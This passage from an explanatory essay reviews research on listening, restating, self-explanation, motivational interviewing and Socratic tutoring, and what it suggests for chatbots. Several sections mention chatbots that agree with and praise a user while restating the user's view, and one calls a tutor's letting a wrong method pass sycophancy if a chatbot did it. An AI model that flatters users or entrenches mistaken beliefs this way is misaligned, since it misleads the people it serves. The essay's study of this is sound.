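- The speaker feels responsible for having persuaded someone, and so becomes more committed to the argument.
- The speaker takes the repetition as a sign that the argument is good.

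They consider the last of these most plausible, but their experiments don't distinguish between them. If vividness is enough, even a chatbot's neutral restatement could entrench a user's view. If the speaker has to feel validated, a restatement that clearly isn't an endorsement should be safer, and praise should be worse. The instructions in the second experiment combined restatement with agreement and praise, much as the chatbots did in the logs Moore and colleagues studied.

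A chatbot that restates a user's argument could also affect the user more or less than a fellow student would. A student who adopts someone's argument might have disagreed, so the speaker has some reason to take it as support. A chatbot that restates whatever it receives provides no such evidence, and a user who knows this may discount it. But a chatbot can return to one user's argument in every reply, whereas the student in the experiment had two people to listen to and a bell that changed the topic every two minutes.

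People may not notice that their opinions have become more extreme. *Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion* describes two experiments in which 15 minutes of discussion with like-minded people made opinions about American presidents and candidates more extreme. Its hypothesis is that people then misremember their earlier opinions as having been more extreme than they were, and so underestimate how much their opinions have changed. If something similar happens with chatbots, users' own reports would be a poor measure of whether a conversation made their opinions more extreme.

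### Can explaining make people more moderate?

The findings so far suggest that the less people explain their opinions, the better. But a well-known series of experiments seemed to show that the effect depends on the kind of explanation. The experiments drew on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in much more detail than they do.

*The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues* (Yılmaz, 2021) describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as a cylinder lock, explain in writing, step by step, how they work, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating was usually lower. The illusion was strong for devices and for natural processes such as earthquakes, and weaker for facts, film plots and procedures such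 as baking biscuits. In a related study by Lawson, nearly half the participants could not correctly fill in the missing parts of a bicycle drawing.

Rozenblit and Keil suggest several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand things. People can see the parts of a bicycle, and may mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. They also seldom have to give a complete explanation, so they have little experience of failing to. And it is harder to judge in advance whether they can explain something than whether they can name the capital of Brazil, because it is hard to know what a good explanation would contain.

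*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the illusion might also support strong political opinions. The 198 American participants rated how well they understood policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, then explained in detail how two of the policies would work. Average ratings of understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among participants who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, the average distance from the middle of the opinion scale fell from 1.41 to 1.28 points, out of a possible 3.

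A second experiment compared this task with listing reasons for one's position. Opinions became more moderate among the 47 people who explained how a policy worked, but did not change among the 65 who listed reasons. In a third experiment, people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning on the issue. Those with the strongest opinions were less likely to donate if they had explained the policy than if they had listed reasons. Fernbach and colleagues propose that people can give reasons without knowing much, because a reason can be a value, a general principle or something they have heard. Explaining how a policy works requires knowledge, so they suggest that trying to do it forces people to notice what they don't know.

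Later experiments mostly fail to support the claim that trying to explain a policy moderates people's opinions of it. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their opinions did not become more moderate. *FORRT's Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication. Yılmaz ran two more replications, with 241 and 250 participants, and did not find that explaining how a policy works lowered either extremity or felt understanding more than giving reasons did. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong after a period of political conflict. People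 who articulated their understanding of a policy took more extreme positions, which is the opposite of the original result.

The replications were larger than the original experiments, and the original changes in opinion were small, so Fernbach's result is probably either false or limited to particular conditions. There is better evidence that trying to explain a mechanism makes people feel less knowledgeable, though Yılmaz's results are a reason for some caution about that too.

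### Exposing a gap and defending a position

People can discover they don't understand a policy and still support it just as strongly. This is not so surprising, because failing to explain how something works is not evidence that it doesn't work. Most people who take aspirin for a headache couldn't describe what it does in the body, and they are right to expect it to help. Someone may also favour a policy because of a value that has nothing to do with how it works. A gap in understanding should weaken a belief only as far as the belief depends on the part the person can't explain.

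The shop owner's belief depends on such a step because it is a claim about cause and effect. The owner can easily give reasons why the logo worked without examining that step. It would be harder, without knowing something about the customers, to answer "What would a customer who walks past every day do differently because of the logo?" In trying to answer, the owner might realise that most sales go to regulars who hardly look at the sign. But the owner could also invent a plausible story, as the students did about firefighters, and would then have a new reason to believe the theory. An explanation is more likely to expose a mistake when it has to fit facts that the person didn't choose, as the boy's account of the heart had to fit the next sentence in his textbook.

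The firefighter experiments also suggest that timing matters. If the chatbot knows that nearby shops had the same rise in sales, it would probably do better to say so before asking the owner to explain why the logo worked. Once the owner has a causal story, they may keep believing it even after the evidence that prompted it is discredited. This is an inference, because Anderson and colleagues varied whether people gave an explanation before the correction, not whether the explanation or the correction came first. Psychologists have directly tested another possible remedy, asking people to explain why the opposite might be true.

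It is less clear whether it helps to expose a gap in someone's knowledge before offering new information. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues) reports that people became more willing to accept economists' views after losing some confidence in their own knowledge. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (Humiston and Rand, 2023) reports that showing people they understand less than they thought can have the reverse effect. A chatbot that shows the owner how little they know about their customers might make the owner more willing to look at the sales figures, or it might make the owner defensive.

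## Does being listened to change what a speaker thinks?

The best argument for reflecting ideas back comes from Carl Rogers, who expected people to examine their own views more honestly when a listener understands them without judging. If he was right, a reply that only reflects a person's idea back could improve their thinking without adding any information. Psychologists have tested his prediction by giving people good or mediocre listeners and measuring the speakers' views afterwards.

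### From feeling safe to noticing contradictions

Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro (2017) proposed in *I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them* that an empathic, non-judging listener makes the speaker less anxious about how they are coming across. In their account, lower anxiety leads the speaker to think about the topic less defensively, notice contradictions in their own attitude, and end up with a less extreme one.

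Psychologists distinguish "objective ambivalence", which is seeing both good and bad in something, from "subjective ambivalence", which is feeling torn about it. They measure the first by asking people to rate the good and bad sides separately, so someone who thinks a new tax would do a lot of good and a lot of harm scores high. In four laboratory experiments on various topics, Itzchakov and colleagues found that good listening made speakers' attitudes more mixed and less extreme. It also weakened the usual link between having mixed views and feeling torn, so speakers seemed better able to tolerate their contradictions.

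In one of the experiments, the effect on ambivalence was stronger among people who already had mixed views. This suggests that listening partly brings out doubts that the speaker already has. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context* (Itzchakov and DeMarree, 2022) illustrates this with an invented example. Carla blames her manager for pressuring her too much. While a friend listens attentively, she remembers a time when she was under even more pressure but enjoyed the job, and concludes that the real problem is her own loss of motivation. Carla recalls the counterexample herself, without any facts from her friend. Similarly, the shop owner from the earlier examples might remember a price cut while talking about the new logo, but only if there had been one.

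### Listeners who disagreed

Speakers might easily mistake a sympathetic listener for someone who agrees. In *Listening to understand*, Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether good listening still works when the speaker knows that the listener holds the opposite view. In the first of their four experiments in Israel, 310 people watched a short video of a disagreement between two colleagues and imagined being the speaker. The better the other colleague listened, the more connected to her they felt, but this experiment didn't measure whether their opinions changed.

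The other three experiments used real conversations. Students read about an issue, wrote a short explanation of their opinion, and later discussed it for ten minutes on Zoom with a trained assistant. They learned beforehand that the assistant disagreed with them, but the assistant never argued. Good listeners kept eye contact, showed interest and summarised the speaker's view at least once, with phrases such as "I want to make sure I understand". Moderate listeners gave little response and appeared distracted at least once. In the last experiment, the assistant pretended to be another student, so that speakers would be less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

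The table shows how much higher speakers scored after good listening than after moderate listening, as effect sizes (*d*).

| What speakers reported | Returning migrants to Sudan (170 people) | Covid vaccination cards (195 people) | Universal basic income (241 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling connected to the listener | 1.11 | 0.97 | 1.45 |
| Having gained insight | Not measured | 0.80 | 1.22 |
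| Having an attitude similar to the listener's | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Having changed their own attitude | Not measured | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The last two experiments also compared speakers' opinions before and after the conversation. Speakers rated their view on a nine-point scale, and the researchers measured each rating's distance from the midpoint, which could be 0 to 4 points. After good listening, the average distance fell from 2.69 to 2.32 for vaccination cards and from 2.02 to 1.71 for basic income. After moderate listening, it rose slightly in both experiments, by amounts that could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of listening was about a third of a standard deviation. After good listening, speakers tended to move towards the middle without changing sides, and they did not reliably become more or less favourable to either policy overall.

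### How well does the evidence support the chain?

The largest effects were on what speakers felt. The researchers measured insight, for example, by asking people how much the conversation had made them "think more deeply about the topic" or helped them understand themselves better, but didn't check whether it had. In *Can high quality listening predict lower speakers' prejudiced attitudes?*, an earlier set of experiments, Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2020) combined results from 952 people and found that good listening had an effect of 1.19 on reported insight, but only 0.46 on openness to change and 0.32 on prejudice itself. Measuring only reported insight would have greatly overestimated how much listening changed people's attitudes.

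The order of the steps is also uncertain. In the 2024 experiments, speakers who felt more connected also reported more insight, and those who reported more insight had less extreme opinions afterwards. This fits the proposed order, and most of the statistical tests favoured it over one with insight before connection. But Itzchakov and colleagues varied only the listening, not connection or insight separately, so they acknowledge they can't conclude that these feelings caused the change.

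Speakers may also have moved towards the middle because it was closer to the listener's position. Someone who strongly supports vaccination cards might soften their view after ten pleasant minutes with an opponent, out of politeness or a wish to return the favour. The researchers mention reciprocity as a possible cause. In the earlier experiments, though, speakers' attitudes changed even when listeners expressed no opinion, so politeness is unlikely to explain the whole effect. It may still explain some of it in the 2024 study.

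It is harder to tell how much of the effect came from reflecting the speaker's ideas back. The good listeners differed from the moderate ones in eye contact, warmth and attention as well as in their summaries, and no group received summaries alone. The moderate listeners also seemed distracted, so part of the difference may have come from speakers reacting to mild rudeness. A text chatbot can offer only words, and these experiments did not measure the effect of the words on their own.

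In the discussion groups that Brauer and colleagues studied, repeating people's arguments strengthened the link between speaking and becoming more extreme. The students in those groups broadly agreed, and the repetition came with praise. In the listening experiments, speakers knew that the listener disagreed, so they had less reason to treat a summary as support. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict, and it probably matters a lot for chatbots, which often agree with a user while restating the user's idea. The explanation remains untested because no experiment described here compared the same listening from someone who agreed and someone who didn't.

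People may still take attention as agreement to some extent even when the listener openly disagrees. In the basic-income experiment, speakers with a good listener thought they had changed the listener's mind more than speakers with a moderate listener did (4.87 against 3.78 on a nine-point scale). Those with a good listener rated the change in their own minds at only 2.39. The difference between good and moderate listening was smaller in the vaccination-card experiment and could have been due to chance.

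Itzchakov and DeMarree describe another way to moderate an opinion, called paradoxical thinking, in which someone responds to an extreme view with an exaggerated version of it. The exaggeration makes the view seem irrational, and the technique seems to work best on people who already hold extreme views, provided the exaggeration doesn't go too far. It apparently works by making people feel that their identity is under threat, which is nearly the opposite of how a good listener makes a speaker feel safe. The reply resembles extension because it goes further in the direction the person already favours, but the technique works only if the person then backs away. A chatbot that sincerely develops the shop owner's theory gives the owner no such reason to back away.

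### Does listening make new information more persuasive?

The largest experiment described here does not support the idea that listening also helps indirectly, by making people more willing to accept information they would otherwise resist. In *Listen for a change?*, professional canvassers spoke by video for about ten minutes with each of 1,485 people in the United States about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly decided whether each canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether they would listen without judgment.

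The story reduced prejudice and changed attitudes to policy, and these effects lasted. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and led them to think more about the issue, but the story was just as persuasive without it. Roni Porat, one of the researchers, concluded in Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* that listening's role in changing minds "may be more limited than previously thought".

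People in the American experiment liked a good listener more and thought harder, but were no easier to persuade. This weakens the broader claim that lowering people's defences makes them much more open to the other side. It doesn't contradict the Israeli experiments, which measured whether opinions became more moderate when the listener did not try to persuade. *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides* (Moin, 2025) reports greater self-insight and some attitude change after listening training for people with opposing views, but describes the evidence as only "semi-causal".

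### Choosing which half of a sentence to repeat

Unlike the good listeners in these experiments, counsellors who practise motivational interviewing try to lead speakers to a particular conclusion. They help people who are undecided about changing a behaviour, such as drinking, smoking or skipping medication, and much of what they say is reflection. According to *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*, reviews have found that the method reduces substance abuse, with effects that vary but are usually small to moderate.

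Counsellors distinguish "change talk", in which clients speak in favour of changing, from "sustain talk", in which they speak against it. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language* gives "I want to cut back on using marijuana" as an example of change talk. Many people do both at once, like a client who says, "I know the drinking is hurting my marriage, but it's the only way I can relax." A counsellor could answer "You're worried about your marriage" or "Drinking helps you relax." Both restate the client accurately, but the first will probably lead the client to talk about the marriage, and the second about the pleasures of drinking.

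According to a core principle of *Motivational Interviewing*, people are more likely to accept and act on opinions they voice themselves, and arguing for a position often makes them more committed to it. Counsellors use this tendency to strengthen a client's resolution, but it can also entrench a mistaken belief.

The counsellor's questions follow the same logic. If a client rates the importance of changing as five out of ten, the counsellor asks why they didn't choose a lower number, because the client has to answer with reasons for changing. If the counsellor asked why the number wasn't higher, the client would probably give reasons for staying the same. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review for veterinary practice, says that reflections can also "selectively reinforce change talk".

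Recordings of counselling suggest that clients follow these cues. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analysed what patients with schizophrenia said after each kind of counsellor remark in 66 sessions. Change talk usually came after reflections and questions about taking medication, while sustain talk came mainly after reflections about not taking it. When counsellors asked about not taking medication, patients responded with sustain talk 58% of the time and change talk 8% of the time. Questions that covered both sides drew more balanced answers, with 36% change talk and 19% sustain talk.

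Remarks that affirmed patients or emphasised their control over the decision led to a neutral statement nine times out of ten, though the researchers had expected more change talk. In these sessions, the topic the counsellor took up seems to have mattered more than whether the counsellor was encouraging.

This evidence is weaker than an experiment because counsellors choose their reflections in response to what clients are already saying. A client who has just complained about side effects is likely to hear a reflection about them, but is also likely to keep complaining whatever the counsellor says. The percentages therefore probably overstate the counsellors' influence.

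There is also some evidence that clients' statements predict what they do later. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a study of 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs. They seldom said that they didn't want to change or couldn't, but those who did were considerably less likely to abstain over the next three months. Giving reasons for change was associated with larger reductions in use after one month, while stating a commitment to change did not predict later use. However, people who say they won't change may already be determined to keep drinking, in which case the statement reveals their intention but doesn't cause it.

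The broadest evidence comes from meta-analysis. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2017), in *The long view of meta-analysis*, planned to combine 36 studies with 3,025 participants. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarises what appears to be the same team's finished analysis. Where counsellors used more of the techniques that motivational interviewing recommends, clients produced much more change talk (statements in favour of changing), but also more sustain talk (statements against it). The share of change talk in everything clients said for or against change predicted whether they changed their behaviour, but the amount of change talk did not. Advising, confronting and directing clients was associated with more sustain talk and no more change talk. The analysis found no support for the theory that the relationship itself,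 including the counsellor's empathy, contributes to these effects.

Reflection thus seems to get people talking about both sides of a decision, and the balance between them may matter. A counsellor can try to shift that balance because the goal, such as taking prescribed medication or drinking less, is usually clear. It is likely to be good for the client, who often half wants to do it already. The shop owner, by contrast, needs to find out what is true before committing to a plan. A chatbot that reflects only the owner's enthusiasm for branding may be using an effective motivational technique in support of an untested theory. If the owner has also mentioned a price cut, repeating both points would at least keep the doubt in the conversation.

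### What do generated reflections add?

A University of Toronto team built MIBot, a chatbot for smokers who were undecided about quitting. The first version only asked scripted questions. Later versions, described in work published in 2023, also used an early language model to reflect the smoker's answers back, so comparing the versions gives a rough estimate of what reflections add. A week after the conversation, smokers were more confident that they could quit whichever version they had used, and their confidence rose only slightly more with the versions that included reflections.

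The researchers tested each version on a different group of smokers during development, so small differences between versions may reflect differences between the groups. Current models also write much better reflections. But the pattern is consistent with research on self-explanation, in which people benefit from producing an answer themselves, so much of MIBot's effect may have come from its questions.

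### Feeling understood and understanding better

Some people who use AI to think about their problems compare it to a mirror. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people, nearly all graduate students, who had each written about a recent stressful experience. A language model, GPT-4o, then rewrote each account more constructively. Such a tool might, for example, turn "I failed" into "I am learning".

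Most participants felt less negative afterwards, but they also found the new version less authentic and less their own. Some saw the AI as a mirror that validated them, some as another version of themselves, which could be motivating or alienating, and others as an outsider whose advice they had to judge. These perceptions depended partly on how well the rewritten text matched the person's own style and emotions. This suggests that designers face a trade-off, because text that closely matches what users already feel is easy to accept but may teach them little, while text that offers a new perspective may feel like somebody else's.

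In *Talking to an AI Mirror*, Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025) built chatbots that imitated each user's way of talking, and in some cases the way that user would support a friend. In an experiment with 180 people, users engaged more with these "self-clones" than with a chatbot that acted as a generic counsellor. Engagement included interest, emotional connection and finding the approach suitable. It can keep people using a helpful tool for longer, but as Shirvani and colleagues point out, it doesn't guarantee better mental health.

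Neither study tested whether users came to understand their situation more accurately, so calling the AI a mirror only describes how the conversation felt. Weizenbaum found with ELIZA that people can feel understood by a program that understands almost nothing. An accountant who bluntly tells the shop owner that sales rise every spring can teach the owner something important, even if the owner feels misunderstood.

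Feeling understood may still be worthwhile in itself, and the listening experiments suggest that it sometimes helps people consider a second side of an issue. Carla, who decided that her real problem was a loss of motivation, may have reached a wiser conclusion than her first. Or her manager may really be giving her too much work, and she has talked herself out of an accurate complaint. Her friend's attentive listening can't show her which is true, and she would learn more by comparing her workload with a colleague's.

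## Do tutors who ask questions teach more than tutors who explain?

Carla's friend could listen attentively without knowing anything about her workload, but a tutor usually knows the answer and can either explain it, which education researchers call didactic tutoring, or use Socratic questioning. Experiments often find little difference in how much students learn from the two styles, even though people tend to learn more when they explain things for themselves. The results seem to depend on how much the student already knows and on whether the student has to use the explanation or only read it.

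### How a Socratic tutor works

Rosé, Moore and colleagues recorded both styles in a course on basic electricity for *A Comparative Evaluation of Socratic versus Didactic Tutoring* (2001). In one exercise, students had to find places in a simulated circuit where a meter would show a voltage. A common mistake was to measure across a closed switch, where the reading is zero because the two ends don't differ in charge.

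The tutor first asked one student who made this mistake whether a switch is a source, which supplies energy like a battery, or a load, which uses energy like a light bulb. The student called it a source, because no energy flows when it is off. The tutor agreed that no energy flows then, but asked whether the switch makes electricity flow or only lets it through. The student replied that a switch doesn't create energy. Further questions led the student to conclude that a switch isn't a load either, and that its ends don't differ in charge, so there is no voltage to measure. The student then worked out where to put the meter's leads.

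With another student, the tutor began by explaining that every point on a conductor is electrically the same, so the meter needs a difference such as the one across a battery or a bulb. She then asked where the leads should go. The student answered, "to the light bulb, it seems to be my only source", and the tutor said "Right". The student chose the right place, but a bulb is a load, not a source. The student may have misunderstood what a source is or just used the wrong word, and the tutor didn't ask which. In the Socratic conversation, a similar confusion came out in the first answer, so the tutor could deal with it.

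A Socratic tutor can also use a question to bring in counterevidence. *Pragmatics and Pedagogy* (Person, Kreuz and colleagues, 1995) quotes a geography lesson in which a student says that Louisiana grows rice because it has a lot of water. The tutor asks whether Washington and Oregon grow much rice too. The student doubts it, explaining that those states have plenty of water but the wrong climate and not enough flat land. The student supplied all the reasoning, but the tutor chose two states that would expose what the first answer left out.

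### A small experiment in favour of asking

Rosé and colleagues randomly assigned 20 university students who knew little or nothing about electricity to Socratic or didactic tutoring. The same tutor taught them all through typed messages. In the didactic lessons, the tutor asked questions after explaining, including about 70% as many open-ended ones as in the Socratic lessons.

The average test score rose from 10.4 to 27.5 points with Socratic tutoring and from 14.3 to 25.5 with didactic tutoring. Both groups spent a little over three hours on the course. The difference between the gains was about one standard deviation, which is large, but with so few students it could be due to chance.

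The groups also differed in ability. The Socratic students had averaged 1161 on the SAT, an American college entrance test, and the didactic students 961. When the researchers accounted for SAT scores, which they had for 17 students, the advantage of Socratic tutoring was no longer statistically reliable. Rosé and colleagues also note that the course taught 47 rules and that more Socratic than didactic students improved on each one, which they calculate would be extremely unlikely by chance. But the 47 results all came from the same 20 students, so a few quick learners in one group could have shifted most of the results in that group's favor.

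### When a conversation teaches more than a text

Six years later, VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, including Rosé, reviewed the research on tutoring in *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (2007) and counted her experiment among those that had not shown an advantage for more interactive teaching. They noticed that tutoring usually did better than lessons in which students only read or listened, but usually no better than lessons in which students also had to solve problems or answer questions.

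In one experiment, Michelene Chi and colleagues trained tutors to prompt students instead of explaining. Their students did most of the talking but learned no more than students whose tutors taught as usual and did most of the talking themselves. In a separate experiment, students learned as much from watching a computer tutor lecture as from conversing with it. When the researchers added probing questions that nobody had to answer, students learned more from the lecture than from the conversation. The questions may have contained extra information, but they may also have made students think harder about what they were hearing.

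Few of these experiments had made sure that both groups covered the same content. VanLehn and colleagues therefore ran seven experiments on physics, with questions such as whether a light car or a heavy truck feels the greater force in a head-on collision. (The forces are equal, but the car's motion changes more because it is lighter.) In most of the experiments, students first wrote a short explanation. Some then discussed its flaws with a human or computer tutor. The human tutor was told not to lecture, and the computer tutor tried to draw out each missing point, stating it only if the student didn't supply it. Other students read a short text on the same points and revised their explanation.

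| Students | What they studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Had taken college physics | Material written for such students | Conversation no better than text |
| Had not taken college physics | Material written for beginners | Conversation no better than text, except for one computer tutor on one of three tests |
| Had not taken college physics | Material written for students who had | Human tutors better than text, in one experiment for the whole group and in another only for students with low starting scores |
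| Had taken college physics | A textbook, with no questions to answer | Conversation with a computer tutor better; the textbook no better than no teaching |

The largest effect came from the first experiment in which beginners studied material too advanced for them. Beginners who spoke with a tutor outscored those who read the text by 1.64 standard deviations, and those who typed to a tutor outscored the readers by 0.80. The spoken lessons took about twice as long as the reading (167 minutes against 85), though VanLehn and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically reliable.

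They explain the pattern with the zone of proximal development, a term from developmental psychology for the range of tasks someone can manage with help but not alone. Students who can follow a text by themselves don't need a tutor to take them through it, but those who can't may give up or miss steps, and a tutor can notice this and help.

The tutoring may have helped for reasons other than the tutors' questions. VanLehn and colleagues suggest that the human tutors may have explained ideas the text left unexplained, such as treating horizontal and vertical motion separately. Or the conversation may have kept students from skimming, or given them corrections at the steps they got wrong. The experiments don't show which of these helped. So the results support tutoring for people studying material that is too advanced for them, but they don't show that a tutor should refuse to explain. For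 someone who can follow a clear explanation, a chatbot that gives one and then asks the person to apply it may well teach as much as one that only asks questions.

### What a learner must already know

A question can only draw out what a person knows or can infer. The geography student could answer the question about Washington and Oregon because they already knew what those states were like. In one of the algebra lessons that Person and colleagues studied, a student had to decide whether a 64-ounce bottle of juice or a one-gallon bottle was better value, and asked how many ounces are in a gallon. Nobody can deduce that convention from the prices, so the tutor should say that a gallon is 128 ounces.

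When a student doesn't know an answer, tutors sometimes make the question easier until answering it takes almost no knowledge. A tutor in the same collection asked which type of measurement scale a variable used, and the student didn't know. The tutor prompted, "Nominal or...?" and the student correctly replied, "Ordinal." Since the tutor had practically eliminated one of the few possible answers, it is hard to say whether the student had learned anything. A chatbot that asks the shop owner, "Could something else have raised sales, perhaps the season?" might get a "yes" that shows just as little understanding.

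It is also hard to find out what someone knows by asking them. Tutors in these lessons often ended an explanation with something like "you understand that, right?", but students are poor judges of their own understanding. When asked directly, one student said twice that word problems were no trouble. The student admitted "I can't write the equations" only when the tutor asked for one to fit a problem about two people's earnings.

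Socratic tutoring is demanding because the tutor has to know the subject well enough to recognise the cause of an unexpected mistake and choose a question that exposes it. Person and colleagues report that few tutors do this. Exceptionally good tutors may be different. In *The wisdom of practice*, Lepper and Woolverton (2002) found that highly effective tutors taught mostly through leading questions and gradual hints, while keeping track of students' confidence as well as their knowledge. But such tutors probably have many other skills, so their success doesn't show that an average tutor would teach better by imitating their questions.

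### Restating an idea so that the student can check it

Some teachers use a technique called revoicing, in which they restate what a student has said, perhaps adding an inference the student left unspoken, and ask whether the student accepts the new version. O'Connor and Michaels (1993), in *Aligning academic task and participation status through revoicing*, analyse three classroom examples and argue that the technique gives students credit for the teacher's inference while leaving them free to reject it, and helps them learn to take part in intellectual discussion.

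A chatbot could revoice the shop owner's theory by saying, "So if the logo brought people in, you'd expect more first-time customers, not just regulars spending more. Is that what you think happened?" Unlike a bare restatement, this adds a consequence of the theory that the owner can check against the shop's records.

Revoicing resembles the tentative reflections that Carl Rogers came to recommend, and it has the same limit. Users can correct a chatbot's misreading of their theory, but they may not be able to correct a mistake in the theory itself. If the chatbot adds an inference, they might also accept it because it sounds clever, and then feel surer of an argument that the chatbot partly made.

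Pycock, a Canadian teacher, contrasts revoicing with the routine in which a teacher asks a question, a student answers, and the teacher says "What an excellent answer." He came to see this routine as restrictive and hoped revoicing would open up discussion, but it doesn't always seem to. In *Revoicing in a Multilingual Classroom*, Enyedy, Rubel and colleagues (2008) studied a high-school algebra class and questioned the common assumption that revoicing necessarily comes with argument among students. A teacher or chatbot can restate an idea and ask "Is that right?" without inviting anyone to challenge it.

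### Why human tutors avoid saying "no"

Human tutors can also be too agreeable. Person and colleagues examined recordings of graduate students teaching research methods to 27 undergraduates, and of high-school students teaching algebra to 13 seventh-graders. Drawing on an earlier analysis, they report that when an answer contained errors, tutors gave positive feedback about as often as negative. When an answer was vague, the feedback was usually positive.

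One undergraduate had to define an inferential statistic, which is a statistic that researchers use to generalise from a sample to a larger population. The student said that it gives information about something that is going to happen. The tutor began her reply with "Also" and then talked about surveys, so the student may well have thought the answer was correct. In an algebra lesson, a student showed the tutor a method of multiplying that didn't work. The tutor said, "Right. Well, see that's one way to do it", and then recommended the standard method because most people prefer it.

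That last remark would count as sycophancy if a chatbot had made it. Person and colleagues attribute it to ordinary politeness. People try to protect one another's "face", or self-image, and a correction threatens it. Letting a small mistake pass often does no harm in everyday conversation, but a student who hears "that's one way" may keep using the method. Brummernhenrich and Jucks (2013), in *Managing Face Threats and Instructions in Online Tutoring*, also note that tutors often avoid direct negative feedback, and suggest that tutors may be trying to protect the learner's face.

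Politeness seemed more common in the research-methods lessons than in algebra. Person and colleagues think this is because a tutor can interpret a loosely worded idea generously, but not a wrong number. The comparison is tentative because the tutors also differed in age and the researchers picked out examples instead of counting polite remarks. If it is right, the pressure to be agreeable would be strongest for questions people often bring to a chatbot, such as whether a business plan makes sense.

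Socratic tutoring can look like politeness at first, because the tutor lets a mistake stand while asking questions that lead the student to find it. One student wanted to run an experiment on whether divorce makes children depressed, which would be unethical because the researchers would have to decide which parents divorced. The tutor said "I'm curious" and asked how he would do it. After the student had struggled with the details for several turns, the tutor asked, "are you manipulating anything?" The student realised that he wasn't, so the study he was describing was not an experiment.

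A gentle question can also fail. Another tutor noticed that a student hadn't labelled the axes of a graph, and asked whether she wanted to do anything else before finishing. The student suggested drawing a line, and thought of the labels only after another hint. Person and colleagues recommend agreeing on ground rules before a lesson, so that students know the tutor will sometimes tell them they are wrong and don't take it as an insult.

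### A Socratic chatbot in the classroom

Language models make it cheap to give every student a tutor that asks questions. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, built a chatbot called MAIKE that helps students improve an argumentative essay without writing any of it. MAIKE first identifies the essay's claims, the reasons given for them and any replies to opposing views, and labels each as strong or weak. It also assesses the whole essay's logic, persuasiveness and treatment of other viewpoints. It then generates eight critical questions based on this analysis and picks one.

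The conversation about each question has two stages. In "Think" mode, MAIKE asks follow-up questions about the student's reasoning. In "Write" mode, it asks how the student will change the essay as a result. When the student submits a new version, MAIKE compares it with the old one and starts again.

The researchers illustrate the design with a made-up example. A student writes that getting the right answer means we have learned. MAIKE asks how a right answer shows this. The student replies that it might only show copying, and decides that someone who has really learned could explain the answer and solve a similar problem without AI. The student then rewrites the passage to say so.

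In June and July 2026, the team tested MAIKE with 65 students, mostly about 17 years old, at four Swiss secondary schools. Each student wrote an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then had about an hour to improve it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly gave some students MAIKE and the others a simpler chatbot. Both chatbots ran on the same language model, had the same "Think" and "Write" modes, and had instructions not to supply answers or text for the essay. The simpler one worked from a single set of instructions and did not analyse the essay or prepare questions in advance.

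Two teachers scored the first and last versions without knowing which came first or which chatbot the student had used. The main analysis left out three students who had hardly attempted the task.

| Result | MAIKE (30 students) | Simpler chatbot (32 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Students whose overall score rose | 40% | 41% |
| Students whose overall score fell | 0% | 9% |
| Students whose logic improved | 17% | 34% |
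| Messages about the ideas in the essay | 56% | 44% |
| Messages about wording, layout or what to do next | 32% | 44% |

Students who used MAIKE wrote more about their ideas, but their essays were no more likely to improve. The difference in what they wrote about is also uncertain, because when the researchers compared individual students, it was no longer statistically reliable after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They also counted a message as being about ideas if the student was responding to an idea from the chatbot, so students may not have thought of more ideas themselves. Only three students' scores fell with the simpler chatbot, which is too few to show that MAIKE protects against bad revisions. Students who used the simpler chatbot also did better on logic.

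The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The teachers graded each quality of the essay as weak, fair or good, so a modest improvement might not have changed the grade. The researchers dropped two of the five qualities, including how well students used evidence, because the teachers disagreed so much about them. The language model was small, and a more capable one might have produced better questions. The students also wrote only one essay, with the chatbot's help, so the trial didn't test whether they could argue better on their own afterwards.

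Both chatbots in the trial were supposed to ask questions rather than tell students what to write, so the trial did not compare asking with telling. It compared an elaborate way of choosing questions with a simple one, and the elaborate way did not lead to clearly better essays. A developer might therefore get much of whatever benefit there is by giving the chatbot a short instruction to leave the thinking to the student. This is only a possibility, because the trial had no group that worked alone or used a chatbot that gave answers.

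Favero and colleagues describe two other experiments, published in 2026, with results more favourable to Socratic chatbots. In one, by Wang, people writing in a second language improved more at using evidence and dealing with counterarguments when a chatbot asked them questions than when they received ordinary feedback from teachers and classmates. They did not improve more at stating their own position. In the other, Namaziandost and Teng found that learners of English improved more in critical thinking and argument with a Socratic chatbot than with a general-purpose one or none. A general-purpose chatbot may give learners a finished argument, so the Socratic chatbot's advantage over it could come from withholding answers as much as from asking good questions.

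MAIKE would not be enough for the shop owner, because it doesn't look anything up or check whether a claim is true.

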